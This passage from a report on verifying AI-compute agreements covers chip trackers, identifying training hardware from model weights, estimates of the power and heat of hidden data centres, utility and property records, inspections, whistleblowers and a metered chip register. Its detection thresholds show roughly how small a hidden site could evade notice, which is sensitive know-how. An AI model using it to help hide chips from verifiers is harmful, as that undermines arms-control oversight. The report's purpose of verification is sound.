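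Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions* reports that US agencies have begun secretly placing trackers in some high-risk shipments of AI servers. The trackers can expose a smuggling route and help investigators pursue particular suspects, but they are not a way to count a country's chips.

A finished model can also provide evidence of which chips trained it. Before training, software fills a model's weights with pseudorandom numbers, and how it distributes them depends on the chip's design. Some of these numbers survive training. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* describes how the researcher Will Depue used them to identify the chips that trained published models. The results matched the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware was already public.

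Depue also found traces of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China. The traces don't show how many chips the companies used or whether the chips were in China, since the companies could have rented them abroad. The method also needs a model's weights, so it can't reveal anything about a model whose developer keeps them secret.

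### How large a hidden site would be

Running chips use electricity and give off heat. The table estimates how much of each to expect from a hidden site of a given size. It assumes that each H100, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kilowatt, as Latif and colleagues measured, and that cooling and other losses add a quarter. It also assumes that each H100 runs at half its peak of about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The last column gives the area over which full midday sunlight, at about 1 kilowatt per square metre, delivers the same power.

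| H100s at the site | Power needed | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Equivalent area of sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.9 megawatts | 8.5 years | 0.1 hectares |
| 5,000 | 6 megawatts | 15 months | 0.6 hectares |
| 26,000 | 33 megawatts | 3 months | 3 hectares |
| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | 23 days | 13 hectares |

No published study appears to have tested how small an undeclared data centre can be and still be found using satellites or utility records, so the detection limits that follow are rough judgements based on these figures.

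A site of 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide from satellites because it needs a large electrical substation, a lot of cooling equipment and probably many months of construction. A site of 26,000 chips would still need visible equipment, but from above it could look like an ordinary data centre or a factory. A site of 5,000 chips might fit inside an existing industrial building with few changes to the outside.

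Heat measurements lead to a similar conclusion. Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which has to leave the building. The US government's Landsat satellites record heat in one-hectare squares, 100 metres on each side. A 33-megawatt site would release as much heat as midday sunlight delivers to about three of these squares, and should be easier to notice at night. A 6-megawatt site would release less heat than midday sunlight delivers to one square, so it could easily go unnoticed among other warm buildings. Even a clear heat signal doesn't show whether the building contains AI chips, other computers or furnaces.

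Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to their six layers of verification because these sources are less robust. A satellite image can give inspectors a reason to visit a building or show that one is still under construction, but it can't show what the computers inside are doing.

Utility records could reveal smaller sites. A 6-megawatt customer uses about as much electricity as 5,000 American homes, so its supplier would know. Even a site with 750 chips, drawing 0.9 megawatts, would normally appear as a large commercial account. But factories, cold stores and ordinary data centres use as much electricity as these sites, so the verifier would need a list of known users to compare with the records.

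Malaysia may soon be able to compare data centres' AI chip imports with their power use. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose both, The Vanguard USA reports. If a company declared 2,000 H100s but its data centre used 10 megawatts, those chips would not account for about 7.5 megawatts.

Property records can also suggest how many chips a company could run. Tom's Hardware reported that in April a landlord in Malaysia ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. Under the table's assumptions, that capacity could power about 55,000 H100s. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

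These records are much less useful for finding a site that a government wants to hide. The government can tell the utility and the landlord to stay silent, and a site with its own generators may have no electricity bill. Foreign satellites would then be among the few sources that don't depend on anyone inside the country.

### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can visit a suspicious building, or check that registered chips are where the operator says they are. A random sample of the chips is enough, as in Shavit's scheme, but the inspectors have to choose it after they arrive so that the operator can't prepare only those chips.

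Seeing a server doesn't prove that the registered chips are in it. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies passing audits with replica servers that don't work, while the real chips are somewhere else. An inspector could ask each chosen chip to sign a new random number and check the signature against the register. A replica without the chip's key would fail. This would also work in a data centre with no internet connection, because the inspector could bring the equipment that sends the number.

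People who work at a hidden site may report it. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes that cover all parts of an agreement, narrowly limit what staff may disclose, and keep the reports unpublished. Interviews with staff could reveal inconsistencies even if nobody volunteers information.

The more people know about a secret site, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 99 per cent for a site known to 500 people and 18 per cent for a site known to 20. The real chances are not independent, because a government running a secret site would choose loyal staff and could threaten them all. A large project would still need builders, electricians and suppliers as well as engineers, and many of them might guess what the building was for.

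Intelligence agencies can combine reports from human sources with intercepted messages and satellite images. Unlike an inspection regime, they don't need the other state's consent. But other countries may find an agency's conclusions hard to check, and the agency may choose to let a violation go unanswered rather than reveal how it found out. A treaty secretariat would usually need an agency to point it to a site that its own inspectors could then ask to visit.

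### A register for the metered halls

All these methods become more useful if the parties keep a shared register of chips. Each entry would list the chip's model, its public key or fingerprint, its owner and the hall where it is installed. The operator would update the entry whenever it moved, sold or scrapped the chip.

Location checks would confirm that a chip is still in the right region, but their margin of error, 20 kilometres or more, is too large to show which hall it is in. Inspectors could confirm the hall by challenging a random sample of chips inside the building. After that, the power meter would help show whether the number of chips there had changed.

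Suppose the register lists 10,000 H100s in a hall and nothing else that uses much power. At full load, the servers should draw about 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a meter on the servers' supply reads 13 megawatts, the hall may contain about 3,000 unregistered chips. If it reads less than 0.7 megawatts, some of the registered chips must be off or missing, because 10,000 idle H100s alone would draw more than that. Readings between these levels are less informative, since 5,000 busy chips could draw as much as 10,000 partly busy ones.

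The register would also give an estimate of how many chips no meter covers:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips in metered halls − chips in sealed storage − chips scrapped

If factories had made a million H100s and inspectors could account for 990,000, the remaining 10,000 could perform 10^26 operations in nearly eight months. A 1 per cent error in the register could therefore hide a large training run. The verifier would have to witness the destruction of scrapped chips and seal those in storage, because a working chip falsely listed as scrapped or stored would disappear from the count.

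A complete list of a rival's chips and data centres would be sensitive because it could help someone plan an attack. The operator could keep the list and hand over only hashes, as in re-execution, then reveal the entries that the verifier picks at random. This would protect most of the details, though the verifier would still need totals for each metered hall.

A chip register's initial count would be its least reliable part. Chips already sold may have changed hands several times, and some older ones can't sign a reply to a location check. Smugglers may have moved anywhere from tens of thousands of chips to a million, so a register started now couldn't begin with an accurate total. The error would matter less as those chips became too old for frontier development.
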